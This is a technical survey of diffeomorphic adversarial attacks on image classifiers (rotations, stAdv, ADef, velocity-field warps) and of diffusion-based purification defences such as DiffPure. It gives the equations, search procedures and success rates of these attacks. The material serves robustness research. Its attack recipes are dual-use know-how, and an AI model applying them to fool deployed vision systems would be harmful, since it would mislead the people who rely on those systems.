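# Diffeomorphic adversarial examples and generative purification

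## Adversarial images, smooth deformations and purification

A diffeomorphic adversarial example is an image that an attacker has warped smoothly and reversibly, without adding noise, so that a classifier mislabels it but a person still sees the same thing. Generative purification is a defence that passes every input through a generative model, which is trained to produce natural-looking images, and gives the classifier the output instead of the original. Purifiers were designed mostly for noise-like changes, so researchers disagree about whether purification can remove a warp.

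### Adversarial examples and the pixel norm

An image classifier takes an array of pixel values, scores each possible label, and predicts the label with the highest score. Suppose it labels an image x correctly. *ADef* (Alaifari, Alberti and Gauksson, 2018) defines an adversarial example as a second image y that a person cannot tell apart from x but that the classifier labels differently. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, classes making such images as evasion, in which the attacker changes only the inputs to a trained model, whereas a poisoning attacker interferes with training.

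Attackers find these images with the same tool that engineers use to train the classifier. Training relies on a loss, a number that grows as the classifier does worse on the correct label, and on the gradient of that loss with respect to the model's weights, which shows how to adjust them. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes the gradient with respect to the pixels. The result has one entry per pixel value, and the sign of the entry shows whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss. The attacker then takes a small step in the harmful direction and repeats:

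x_{i+1} = x_i + α · sign(∇L(f(x_i), c))

Here f is the classifier, c the correct label, L the loss and α the step size. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta et al., 2026) gives this as the update rule of projected gradient descent, the standard attack of this type. "Projected" means that after each step the attacker pulls any pixel value outside the permitted range back into it. The steps can be tiny because the effects of changing many pixel values add up. To a first approximation, moving every value by ε in its worst direction raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, and the gradient has 3,072 entries even for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels.

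An adversarial image has to look the same to a person as the original, or the attacker could just replace a cat with a dog. Nobody can write that condition as a formula, so most researchers instead limit the norm of the additive perturbation r = y − x, which adds a small number to each pixel value. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of r, and the L∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single value, max |r_j|.

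For CIFAR-10, a widely used set of small photographs in ten classes, the usual limit is 8/255 in the L∞ norm. Each red, green or blue value is commonly stored as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the limit allows a shift of at most eight levels. A value of 128, for example, can change to anything from 120 to 136. On a scale from 0 to 1, the limit is about 0.031, which is the default in *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing that runs 100 gradient steps of 2/255 each. The limit is easy to enforce and gives every research group the same test. However, it is only a substitute for visual similarity, and it fails for images that look alike but have very different pixel values.

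### Moving pixels instead of changing them

Warped images are the main example of that failure. A flow field, also called a displacement field, lists for each pixel how far and in what direction to move before reading the original image. Treat the image as a function x that gives the colour at every point u of the picture plane, and write τ(u) for the displacement at u. The warped image is then

y(u) = x(u + τ(u)), or in short y = x(id + τ),

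where id is the map that leaves every point in place. If τ is zero everywhere, y is the original. If τ is the same everywhere, the whole picture slides. The direction is easy to get backwards: τ gives the place from which each output pixel takes its colour, so a field that points right moves the picture left.

The point u + τ(u) usually falls between pixels, so the attacker computes its colour by bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels. A displacement of 0.3 pixels to the right gives 70% of the pixel's own value and 30% of its right-hand neighbour's. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that interpolation makes the output differentiable with respect to the flow field, so gradient methods can search over displacements just as they search over pixel values. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018) introduced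 an attack that uses this to find an adversarial deformation, a warp chosen to make a classifier fail.

A warp too small to notice can exceed any usual pixel limit. If a picture has a sharp vertical edge, black (0) on one side and white (1) on the other, shifting it by half a pixel changes the pixels along the edge by 0.5, sixteen times the 8/255 limit. Alaifari and colleagues measured the effect on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with two classifiers that were standard in 2018. On average, the largest displacement in their successful attacks was about 0.6 pixels, and the largest change in a pixel value was about 0.2. That change is roughly twelve times the limit of 4/255, or 0.016, now commonly used in ImageNet robustness benchmarks. The attacks used smoothed flow fields, but the algorithm does not ensure that these are invertible.

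Alaifari and colleagues therefore measure a deformation by the length of the largest displacement in its flow field. They acknowledge that this is not a true distance between images, because different fields can produce the same image. For example, a field can move pixels around within a patch of uniform blue sky without changing the image.

### Folds, tears and diffeomorphisms

Some flow fields describe warps that are impossible on a rubber sheet. A gentle warp might move points A, B, C and D in one row of the image from positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 to 1.2, 2.1, 3.3 and 4.2. This changes their spacing but not their order, and moving each point back would undo it.

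If A and D stay in place but B moves to 3.1 and C to 2.4, the row runs backwards between B and C, so the sheet has folded over itself. Since the warped image takes its colours from these positions, the strip of the original between 2.4 and 3.1 appears three times in a row, with the middle copy mirrored. The sheet tears if everything up to B stays where it is and every point to the right of B jumps two places further right. Neighbouring points on either side of the tear then lie far apart, and the strip between their new positions appears nowhere in the warped image.

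A diffeomorphism rules out folds and tears. It is a smooth, one-to-one map that leaves no place empty and has a smooth inverse. *CoRLD* (2025), a paper on learning shapes from images, gives this definition and stresses its importance in medical imaging, where a warp must not change how the parts of an organ connect. *TPIE* (2024), on image editing, lists tearing, crossing and passing through itself as artefacts of a deformation that is not diffeomorphic. Along a single row, id + τ avoids folds if 1 + τ′(u) stays positive, meaning that the displacement never falls as fast as the position rises. In two dimensions, the determinant of the matrix I + Dτ(u) must stay positive, where Dτ collects the rates of change of τ. Smoothing a flow field makes folds less likely but doesn't exclude them, because a smooth field can still violate this condition.

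One way to guarantee a diffeomorphism is to specify velocities instead of displacements. A stationary velocity field v assigns each point of the plane a fixed velocity, like a steady current in water. Every point drifts with the current for one unit of time:

dφ_t(u)/dt = v(φ_t(u)), with φ_0 = id.

The warp moves each point u to its end position φ_1(u). If v is smooth, two points that start apart can never meet, because reversing the flow would then have to carry a single point back along two different paths. *Learning to Represent Surroundings, Anticipate Motion and Take Informed Actions* (2024), a thesis that builds its transformations this way, explains that the warp can be inverted by following −v for the same time, which returns every point to its start.

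Every diffeomorphism made this way has a flow field τ = φ_1 − id, but many flow fields do not produce diffeomorphisms. Most published attacks search over τ directly and smooth the result. Results on these attacks apply to truly diffeomorphic attacks only if the two behave alike, which is plausible for small, very smooth fields and less so for large or rough ones.

### The data manifold

An image of 3,072 numbers is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. Almost every point in that space looks like static, so random values will, in practice, never produce a photograph. Natural images occupy a thin set inside the space, which researchers call the data manifold, after the mathematical term for a curved surface of any dimension. The term is an idealisation, since nobody can write down the surface's equation, but it helps distinguish changes that keep an image on the manifold from changes that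 move it off.

When a camera turns slightly or the cat in front of it lifts its head, many pixel values change, some of them greatly, but the image at every moment is still a photograph that someone could have taken. These changes move along the manifold. Adding a faint speckle computed from a classifier's gradient to the original photograph leaves it looking the same, but moves it off the manifold because a camera would be unlikely to record such a pattern.

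The difference affects whether a defence can undo an attack. The manifold is like a sheet of paper hanging in a room, with each image a point in the room. A defence that returns every point to the nearest spot on the sheet will undo a change that lifted the point off the paper, but it does nothing if the attacker slid the point along the paper, since the point is already on the sheet. According to *NAPPure* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2025), typical purifiers assume that attacked images lie off the manifold and that purification should drive them back.

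An on-manifold attack produces a plausible natural image. Some attacks are designed to do this. For example, *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for testing whether human viewers notice attacks, includes one that searches an image generator's internal representation and sets no limit on pixel changes. A slight smooth warp may also qualify, because a slightly warped face is usually still a face, but that depends on how "on the manifold" is defined.

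### Diffusion models and purification

A diffusion model is a generative model that learns to reverse the process of adding noise (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026, *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities*). To train one, engineers add Gaussian noise to a natural image by adding an independent random number from a bell curve to each pixel value. They adjust a neural network so that its estimate of the clean image is as close as possible to the original, and repeat this over many images and at every noise level from faint to overwhelming. To generate an image, they start from pure noise, have the network estimate a clean image, move a small step towards that estimate, and repeat at slightly lower noise levels until no noise remains.

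The denoising network D has a useful mathematical property. At noise strength σ,

D(x; σ) ≈ x + σ² ∇ log p_σ(x),

where p_σ(x) is the probability density of noised natural images at x. The correction that the network makes therefore points towards images that are more probable, and at low noise this means roughly towards the data manifold. The formula refers only to the distribution of images, with no term for an attacker or for a class label.

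Purification means processing an input with a generative model before classification in order to remove an attacker's changes. The idea is older than its use of diffusion models. Defense-GAN replaced the input with the closest image that a GAN could produce, a GAN being a generator trained to fool a second network that tries to tell generated images from real ones. PixelDefend adjusted pixel values towards those that an autoregressive model, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it, rated as more probable. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, then proposed DiffPure, which adds a chosen amount of noise to the input and denoises the result. The reasoning, as *FlowPure* (2025) puts it for diffusion purifiers in general, is that the added noise dilutes the attacker's change and the denoiser then removes both together. (The "flow" in that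 title refers to flow matching, a way to train generative models, and not to flow fields.)

The noise must be strong enough to remove the attacker's change but weak enough to preserve the content that determines the label. If it is too strong, the denoiser may produce a clean, natural-looking image that lies on the manifold but belongs to the wrong class. Nguyen and colleagues call this purification error and illustrate it with data clustered around 1 and −1, where a point that starts near 1 receives noise and the denoiser carries it to −1.

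### Measuring a defence

Clean accuracy is the share of test images that a system classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collects both figures for 98 defended CIFAR-10 models published between 2018 and 2024. All were tested against additive perturbations of at most 8/255, so the figures do not measure robustness to warps. The most robust model has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and a robust accuracy of 75.28%, while the best undefended model reaches 99.5% on clean images. The defended models get their robustness from adversarial training, in which engineers attack the classifier during training and teach it the correct labels for the attacked images.

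Robust accuracy also depends on the attack used to measure it. Failing to find an adversarial example does not show that none exists, so a weak attack overstates robustness. The result therefore also depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker can read the model's weights and compute its gradients, while a black-box attacker can at most submit images and observe the answers. Vassilev and colleagues call the cases in between grey-box. They recommend testing against white-box attackers, even though these may be unrealistic, because such tests show how a system performs in the worst case.

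An attacker designs an adaptive attack with knowledge of the particular defence. Full access to the classifier's weights does not make an attack adaptive, because the attacker may still compute it as if there were no purifier. Withstanding such an attack is an easy test for a purifier. An adaptive attacker computes gradients through the purifier and the classifier together, and averages them over many runs because a diffusion purifier usually draws fresh random noise each time. Past experience justifies testing against adaptive attacks. Vassilev and colleagues describe how researchers repeatedly published defences after weak evaluations and stronger attacks then broke them, including 13 in one study.

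### The question in dispute

Researchers disagree about whether generative purification can stop adversarial deformations, particularly diffeomorphic ones. Nie and colleagues present purification as a defence that doesn't assume a particular form of attack, which implies that it should work on warps as well as on noise. The opposing view is that a smooth warp can survive a standard purifier, because the purifier removes noise-like changes and tends to leave natural-looking images alone. Nan and colleagues hold that purification can succeed if the purifier estimates the warp together with the clean image, though their experiments use flow fields that are not guaranteed to be invertible.

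## How adversarial deformations are computed

Every method for computing an adversarial deformation describes a family of warps with a list of numbers, then searches for values that make the classifier fail. In the methods covered here, the list ranges from three numbers to two per pixel. Researchers published the main attacks in 2017 and 2018 and measured their success rates on classifiers that newer models have since overtaken. The attacks are still in use. Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure against stAdv, the attack from *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*, and Nan and colleagues tested NAPPure with a smoothed flow field.

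### Rotations and translations

The simplest attack turns the picture and slides it. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, describe each such warp by an angle θ and two shifts, δu and δv. The pixel at (u, v), measured from the centre of the image, moves to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu
v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv.

The attacker may rotate an image by up to 30° in either direction and shift it by about a tenth of its width. That is 24 pixels on ImageNet, and 3 pixels on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. The attacker can search for the angle and shifts that give the highest loss in three ways. The first starts at a random choice and follows the gradient of the loss for 200 steps. The second tries every combination of 5 × 5 shifts and 31 angles, 775 in total. The third, which takes the least computation,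 draws ten random transformations and keeps the one with the highest loss. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary classifiers under each method.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random transformation | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| 200 gradient steps | 79.8% | 62.7% | 63.1% |
| Worst of ten random transformations | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
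| Grid of 775 | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps reduced accuracy about as much as a single random transformation. This is surprising because gradient methods are standard for additive perturbations and reliably find near-worst ones. To explain it, Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift for a few images. The plots have many peaks, most of them low, and a gradient search climbs the peak nearest its starting point and stops. On MNIST there are fewer peaks but large flat regions, where the gradient is too close to zero to guide the search. The angles that fool a classifier also form scattered bands, so an image can be misclassified at two angles and classified correctly at an angle between them.

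They suspect that these peaks are so hard to escape because there are so few parameters. Having few parameters also makes exhaustive search possible. A grid over three parameters needs only a few hundred points, whereas a grid with just two values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image would have 2^3072. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirms that grid search finds the most damaging rotations and translations, and reports that a finer grid of 7,500 transformations lowers accuracy only slightly further. The accuracies measured with grid search are therefore probably close to the true worst case, which is rarely known for other attacks.

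A 30° rotation moves the corner of a CIFAR-10 image by about 11 pixels, so a person would notice the tilt but still recognise the object. A rotation followed by a shift is a diffeomorphism of the whole plane but not of the picture frame, because some content leaves the frame and black pixels fill the gaps. This lost content does not explain the failures, because the grid attack still reduced accuracy to 6.6% when Engstrom and colleagues surrounded each CIFAR-10 image with enough black canvas to keep all of it in view.

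Robustness to additive perturbations gave little protection against the grid attack. A CIFAR-10 classifier adversarially trained in the L∞ norm kept only 6.0% accuracy under the attack, and on MNIST such training lowered accuracy from 26.0% to 1.2%. Training on the worst of ten random transformations worked much better. Combined with a majority vote over several random transformations of each input, it raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under the attack from 3% to 82%.

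### stAdv: a displacement for every pixel

stAdv gives each pixel its own displacement. A 32 by 32 image then has 2,048 free numbers, two per pixel, and a grid is out of the question. The attacker needs gradients, and bilinear interpolation supplies them. Suppose an output pixel takes its colour from a point a fraction a of the way between a left neighbour of brightness 0.2 and a right neighbour of brightness 0.9. Its value is

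y = (1 − a) · 0.2 + a · 0.9,

which grows by 0.7 for each pixel of displacement. Multiplying this slope by the gradient of the loss with respect to y gives the gradient with respect to the displacement. If the two neighbours had the same brightness, the slope would be zero and the move would have no effect.

The attack is targeted, meaning that the attacker picks the wrong label t in advance. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* chooses the flow field τ that minimises

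L_adv(τ) + λ · L_flow(τ).

With g_i(y) for the score that the classifier gives to label i on the warped image y, the attack term is

L_adv = max( max_{i≠t} g_i(y) − g_t(y), 0 ).

This measures how far the target label trails the best of the others, and it reaches zero once the target is level or ahead. The flow term is

L_flow = Σ_p Σ_{q next to p} ‖τ(p) − τ(q)‖,

which adds up, over all pairs of neighbouring pixels, how differently they move. The weight λ is 0.05 in the main experiments. The minimisation uses L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the objective from recent gradients.

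L_flow penalises differences in displacement between neighbouring pixels, not the size of the displacement. If every pixel moves ten places to the left, the penalty is zero. The attack also has no upper limit on displacement, so its success rates are not comparable with those of an attack that has a fixed limit.

On MNIST, stAdv succeeded on at least 99.95% of images against each of three networks. On CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 99.56% of images against a small ResNet (a widely used design for image networks) and on 98.84% against a network with about a hundred times as many parameters. The displacements concentrate along the edges of objects, as expected from the interpolation formula. On a photograph of a mountain bike, nearly 90% of the flow was on the bike, although the picture contained other objects.

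To test whether people notice the warps, the researchers generated 600 images from ImageNet-style photographs and recruited 93 online workers. Each trial showed an original and its warped version side by side for two seconds, and the worker then chose the more realistic one. Workers chose the warped image in 47.0% of trials (±2.0 points), where 50% would mean the two were indistinguishable. This is good evidence that the warps on these photographs were nearly invisible at a brief glance. It is weaker evidence for the MNIST digits, where the average flow was far larger (0.05, compared with 0.0002 on the photographs, in the paper's measure). Workers also didn't have to name the object, but a warp that people can hardly see is unlikely to change what they would call it.

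Adversarial training on additive perturbations gave some protection against stAdv, but much less than against additive attacks. The small ResNet, trained against projected gradient descent, failed on 21% to 23% of images under two additive attacks and on 49% under stAdv. The researchers also tried to restore the images by replacing each pixel with the average of the 3 by 3 block around it. Earlier work had found that this blur restores accuracy to between 70% and 80% on additive examples, but on stAdv examples for CIFAR-10 it reached only 45% to 50%. When the researchers placed the blur inside the network and computed the attack through both, the attack's success rate returned to nearly 100%.

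### ADef: the smallest warp that crosses the boundary

Alaifari and colleagues approach the same search space from the geometry of the decision. Let F_l(x) be the score of the correct label l, F_k(x) the score of some wrong label k, and f = F_k − F_l. This difference is negative while the classifier is right, so the attacker needs a small τ that raises it to zero. For small displacements, the change in f is approximately linear:

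f(x(id + τ)) ≈ f(x) + Σ_p d(p) · τ(p).

Here d(p) is a two-dimensional vector for pixel p, and it is the product of two gradients: how strongly f responds to the pixel's colour, and how quickly the colour changes as one moves across the image. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives one equation with thousands of unknowns. ADef takes the solution with the smallest sum of squared displacements,

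τ = − f(x) · d / Σ_p |d(p)|².

If three pixels can move only sideways, with d = (3, 0, 1) and f(x) = −2, the sum of squares is 10, so τ = 0.2 · (3, 0, 1) = (0.6, 0, 0.2). The predicted change in f is 3 · 0.6 + 1 · 0.2 = 2, which would bring f to the attacker's target of 0. The middle pixel stays where it is because its entry in d is 0, as it might be in a patch of even colour.

This field can be jagged, so ADef smooths it by blurring d twice with a Gaussian filter, which replaces each vector with a weighted average of those around it. It then rescales the result so that it still solves the linear equation. ADef applies the warp, recomputes the gradients on the warped image, and repeats until the label changes. At each step it can consider several wrong labels and choose the one that needs the smallest displacement.

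Alaifari and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it moves no pixel by more than three pixels in total. On MNIST, ADef succeeded on 99.85% and 99.51% of the correctly classified images for two networks, with an average largest displacement of 1.1 to 1.2 pixels. On ImageNet, it succeeded on 98.94% for Inception-v3 and 99.78% for ResNet-101, after about four steps on average and with displacements about half as large. A one-pixel shift changes a 28-pixel-wide digit much more than a 299-pixel-wide photograph, and some of the MNIST successes are questionable as adversarial examples because the warped digits had begun to resemble their new label. The top of one 4, for example, had curved towards the shape of a 9.

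Truly diffeomorphic attacks have to be smooth, so the width of the filter matters. Alaifari and colleagues repeated the Inception-v3 experiment with different widths, given here as the Gaussian's standard deviation in pixels.

| Filter width | Success | Average largest displacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no smoothing) | 99.1% | 0.53 pixels |
| 1 | 98.9% | 0.60 pixels |
| 2 | 95.9% | 0.77 pixels |
| 4 | 86.7% | 0.96 pixels |
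| 8 | 67.5% | 1.17 pixels |

Mild smoothing barely lowers the attack's success rate, and even with the widest filter the attack still succeeds on two images in three. Some of the decline comes from the three-pixel limit. Alaifari and colleagues consider this limit conservative for very smooth fields, because a broad, gentle shift of four pixels may be harder to see than a sharp shift of two.

In Alaifari and colleagues' tests on MNIST networks trained against projected gradient descent, ADef succeeded on only 6.7% of images for one network and 20.4% for the other. Against networks with the same kind of training, stAdv succeeded on 28% to 50% of images, and rotations succeeded almost always. The three-pixel limit and the different search procedures may each explain part of the difference. Training on ADef's own examples protected the networks less well, and ADef still succeeded on 54% and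 45% of images. Alaifari and colleagues consider this provisional until someone repeats it on ImageNet.

### Testing a flow field for folds

Neither stAdv nor ADef guarantees an invertible warp. In stAdv, a fold between two neighbouring pixels in a row requires their displacements to differ by more than one pixel. With λ at 0.05 and each pair counted twice, that difference adds only a little over 0.1 to the penalty, so the fold lowers the total loss whenever it improves the target label's score by more than that. ADef does not check for folds either.

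A simple sufficient test uses the Lipschitz constant of the displacement, the smallest number L for which

‖τ(a) − τ(b)‖ ≤ L · ‖a − b‖ for all points a and b.

If L is below 1, id + τ is one-to-one. If a and b had the same image, then a + τ(a) = b + τ(b), and the distance between a and b would equal ‖τ(a) − τ(b)‖. But ‖τ(a) − τ(b)‖ is at most L times that distance, so the distance must be zero. The inverse can then be computed by iteration. Starting from u = p and repeatedly replacing u with p − τ(u) converges to the point that maps to p, because each step multiplies the error by at most L. If τ is smooth, the inverse is also smooth, and the map is a diffeomorphism of the plane.

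In the earlier row of points A, B, C and D, the displacements of neighbours under the gentle warp differ by at most 0.2, so L is 0.2 and the row passes. In the folded row, B moves by 1.1 and C by −0.6, a difference of 1.7, so the row fails.

A warp can fail this test and still be invertible. A rotation by θ moves a point at distance r from the centre by 2r sin(θ/2), which makes its Lipschitz constant 2 sin(θ/2). The constant reaches 1 at 60°, although a rotation by any angle is invertible. The determinant of I + Dτ gives a sharper check:

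det = (1 + ∂τ₁/∂u₁)(1 + ∂τ₂/∂u₂) − (∂τ₁/∂u₂)(∂τ₂/∂u₁).

The Jacobian determinant is the factor by which the warp scales a tiny patch of area. It is 1 for a rotation, passes through zero at a fold, and is negative where the warp flips the image over. In practice, one estimates the derivatives from differences between neighbouring pixels and looks for any place where the determinant is zero or less. A positive determinant everywhere rules out folds at each point, but a long strip could still curl round and overlap its own beginning. If the deformation field is zero along the image border, this overlap cannot happen either, and the check misses only folds too small for the pixel grid to reveal.

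The published displacement sizes suggest how often folds might occur. Within a single row, two neighbouring pixels can't swap places if neither moves more than half a pixel. ADef's average maximum displacement on ImageNet is only slightly more than half a pixel, and the filter makes neighbouring pixels move similarly, so many of those warps probably have no folds. Folds are more plausible on MNIST, where displacements are around 1.1 pixels and the filter is narrower. ADef also builds its warp by composing several small ones, and the result is invertible if each small warp is.

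### Diffeomorphisms from velocities

Stationary velocity fields turn that last observation into a guarantee. A computer approximates the exact warp φ_1 by following the velocity field v in many short steps. Scaling and squaring, the usual method, makes this cheap. One divides v by 2^K to get a small displacement, forms the map ψ = id + v/2^K, and then composes the map with itself, replacing ψ with ψ(ψ(u)), K times over. Hossain and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Unify Deformable Shape and Texture Representations for Cardiac Video Classification*, write the result as

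φ ≈ (id + v/2^K)^(2^K),

where the power means repeated composition. Ten compositions do the work of 1,024 steps. A large enough K makes the Lipschitz constant of v/2^K less than 1. Each small step is then invertible, and so is the whole.

A one-dimensional example shows why the division matters. Near the middle of a row, let v(u) = −2u, so that every point moves towards zero at a speed equal to twice its distance from zero. Using v directly as a displacement sends u to u − 2u = −u, which reverses the row. The exact flow sends u to e^(−2) u, or about 0.135u, which squeezes the row but keeps its order. Scaling and squaring gives the following for a point that starts at 1.

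| K | Each small step multiplies the position by | Position after 2^K steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.100 |
| 6 | 0.969 | 0.131 |
| Exact flow | | 0.135 |

For K = 3, the three compositions turn the factor 0.75 into 0.563, then 0.316, then 0.100. The Lipschitz constant of v is 2, so the small step passes the test from K = 2 onwards, and the warp then preserves the order of the points. Accuracy needs a larger K. Following −v should undo the warp exactly, but the two multiplications leave the point at 0.60 instead of 1 with K = 3, and at 0.94 with K = 6. For a general field in two dimensions, interpolation adds further error because ψ(ψ(u)) requires values of ψ between grid points, so a determinant check is still worthwhile.

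An attacker can search over v as easily as over τ. As in stAdv, the gradient of the loss with respect to φ is the gradient with respect to the warped image multiplied by the slope of the original image at φ(u). This gradient then passes back through the K compositions to v. In each composition, a change to ψ affects ψ(ψ(u)) in two ways, by changing the outer map and by moving the point at which the outer map is evaluated. Both effects are differentiable, and standard software for training neural networks adds their contributions to the gradient.

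In the example with K = 3, the velocity has the form v(u) = a·u. The point that starts at 1 ends at (1 + a/8)^8, and the derivative of this final position with respect to a is (1 + a/8)^7, which is 0.133 at a = −2. Changing a to −1.9 should move the final position from 0.100 to about 0.113, and direct calculation gives 0.114.

Medical imaging uses the same computation. Hossain and Zhang train a network to align frames of heart scans by minimising the difference between a warped frame and its target, plus a penalty on the roughness of v. For an attack, one would replace the difference between frames with a term that falls as the classifier's loss on the correct label rises. Capping v also limits the displacement, because a point that never travels faster than half a pixel per unit of time ends within half a pixel of its start. The construction doesn't cover every diffeomorphism. *CoRLD* contrasts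 it with velocity fields that change over time, which take more computation but suit large and complex deformations.

### Random diffeomorphisms and chosen ones

All these attacks look for the worst warp in their family. Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021), in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, asked instead how classifiers respond to a typical one. They needed a way to draw warps at random without favouring any particular shape, and chose the maximum-entropy distribution, the one that assumes least beyond a fixed average roughness. On an image whose sides have length 1, each component of the displacement is a sum of waves,

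τ(u, v) = Σ C_ij · sin(iπu) · sin(jπv), over all i, j ≥ 1 with i² + j² ≤ c²,

where u and v are now the coordinates of a point. Each coefficient C_ij is a random number from a bell curve with mean zero and variance T/(i² + j²). T, which they call the temperature, sets the overall size of the warp. The cut-off c limits how finely it can wiggle. Every wave is zero along the frame, so the edges of the picture stay in place.

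These random fields are not always invertible, and the picture breaks into pieces if T is too large. Petrini and colleagues therefore derive a limit on T by requiring that the warp not turn any direction by 90° or more. This condition is sufficient for invertibility and less strict than the Lipschitz test. The limit is approximately T < 4/(π³c² ln c). For an image n pixels wide, the typical displacement δ in pixels satisfies δ² ≈ (π/4) n² T ln c. On CIFAR-10 with c = 3, a typical displacement of one pixel needs a T of about 0.0011, well below the limit of 0.013, so these warps are almost certainly diffeomorphisms. With c = 15, which they also tried, a one-pixel displacement needs a T above the limit, so some of those warps may fold.

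Their main measure compares a classifier's response to a warp with its response to noise:

R_f = ⟨‖f(τx) − f(x)‖²⟩ / ⟨‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖²⟩.

Here τx is the warped image, f gives the classifier's output scores, and η is random noise that changes the pixel values as much as the warps do on average, measured in the L2 norm. The brackets stand for a typical value (the median, in the main results) over test images and random warps or noise. An R_f of 1 means that warps and noise change the classifier's output equally, and a small R_f means that warps change it much less than noise does.

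Before training, R_f was about 1 for every design they measured. During training, it fell to between 0.01 and 0.1 in the modern designs of the time, but stayed near or above 1 in most tests of older and simpler networks. It rose in fully connected networks, where every unit in a layer receives input from every unit in the previous layer. Petrini (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, likewise finds that networks less sensitive to deformations tend to perform better.

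Across 15 designs trained on CIFAR-10, the test error ε followed

ε ≈ 0.2 · √R_f.

An R_f of 0.01 corresponds to an error of about 2%, and an R_f of 0.1 to about 6%. The correlation between the logarithms of R_f and the error was 0.97. It was only 0.62 when Petrini and colleagues used the response to warps alone, because better classifiers also become more sensitive to noise, which the ratio takes into account. On four other image datasets, the correlation with R_f ranged from 0.74 to 0.94. These results compare existing designs, so they don't establish that lowering R_f would itself reduce the error.

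A low R_f offers little protection against an attacker. ADef fooled a ResNet-101, one of the two architectures Petrini and colleagues measured on ImageNet, on 99.78% of the images it had classified correctly. The largest displacement in each image averaged only about 0.56 pixels, whereas the random diffeomorphisms used to measure R_f typically moved pixels by a full pixel. Engstrom and colleagues found a similar gap between random and adversarial deformations using only rotations and shifts, a family small enough to search exhaustively. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 60.9% under a random rotation and shift, and 2.8% under the worst one.

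Dimension explains part of the gap. For small warps, the loss changes linearly, and only the part of τ along the gradient affects it. In N dimensions, a random vector typically has about 1/√N of its length along any given direction. An unrestricted flow field on a CIFAR-10 image has N = 2,048, so a random field has roughly 1/45 of the effect of an equally large field chosen to follow the gradient. With a cut-off of c = 3, only four waves remain for each component, so N = 8 and the ratio is roughly a third. Smoothness therefore removes much of the attacker's advantage over chance, which is consistent with ADef's lower success under wider filters. The advantage remains for large warps, where the linear estimate no longer holds, as it does for the rotations with only three parameters.

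Petrini and colleagues suggest building attacks from their family of warps by choosing the coefficients instead of drawing them at random. Within the limit on T, an attacker could keep the warps diffeomorphic while searching over very few coefficients. Gradient ascent might then get stuck at low local maxima of the loss, as it did on rotations, so a broad random search would be a sensible first step.

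## The case that generative purification stops attacks of any kind

Adversarial training on additive perturbations protects a classifier only partly against stAdv and hardly at all against rotations and shifts. Training on deformations leaves a classifier vulnerable to additive perturbations. Nie and colleagues cite CIFAR-10 results in which a network trained on stAdv examples was 53.9% accurate under stAdv but only 0.1% under additive perturbations of up to 8/255. Engineers therefore have to guess which attack to train against, which is hard when an attacker can choose among rotations, flow fields, velocity fields and several kinds of additive perturbation.

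With purification, engineers don't have to guess which attack to defend against. They train the generative model on clean images alone, so it cannot specialise in one attack, and they can place it in front of an existing classifier without retraining anything. A good classifier rarely fails on natural images. It should therefore label a purified image correctly, whether the attacker added noise or bent the picture, provided that the purifier both makes the image typical of natural images and keeps the content that determines the label.

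### DiffPure step by step

DiffPure first adds noise to the attacked image x_a in a single calculation:

x(t*) = √α(t*) · x_a + √(1 − α(t*)) · ε, with α(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ β(s) ds).

Here ε is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, and β(t), the rate at which noise enters, rises steadily as t goes from 0 to 1. The image is untouched at t = 0 and almost entirely noise at t = 1, and the engineer chooses a stopping time t* in between.

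With the usual settings for this type of diffusion model (β rising from 0.1 to 20, and pixel values scaled from −1 to 1), a t* of 0.1 gives α = 0.896. The image keeps 95% of its contrast and receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. If the image is scaled back to full contrast, the noise has a standard deviation of about 43 levels on the 0 to 255 scale, more than five times the 8 levels that an additive attacker may use.

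The second stage runs the process backwards from t* to 0 in small steps of length h:

x(t − h) = x(t) + ½β(t)h · x(t) + β(t)h · s(x(t), t) + √(β(t)h) · z.

The first term added to x(t) restores the lost contrast. The second moves the picture towards more probable images, where s is the network's estimate of ∇ log p_t(x). The third adds a little fresh noise z. Nie and colleagues use h = 0.001, so a t* of 0.1 takes 100 steps, each of which runs a large network. The unchanged classifier then labels the result. On their hardware, these 100 steps raised the time to classify one CIFAR-10 image from 0.055 to 10.6 seconds.

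### What the convergence theorem proves

The formal support for the claim about "any kind" of attack is a theorem about distributions. Let p_t be the distribution of clean images after noising up to time t, and q_t the distribution of attacked images after the same noising. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL(p_t‖q_t) is the average of log(p_t/q_t) over images drawn from p_t. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Nie and colleagues prove that

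∂D_KL(p_t‖q_t)/∂t ≤ 0,

with equality only when p_t = q_t. They show that the rate of change equals −½β(t) times the average squared difference between ∇ log p_t and ∇ log q_t, which can't be positive.

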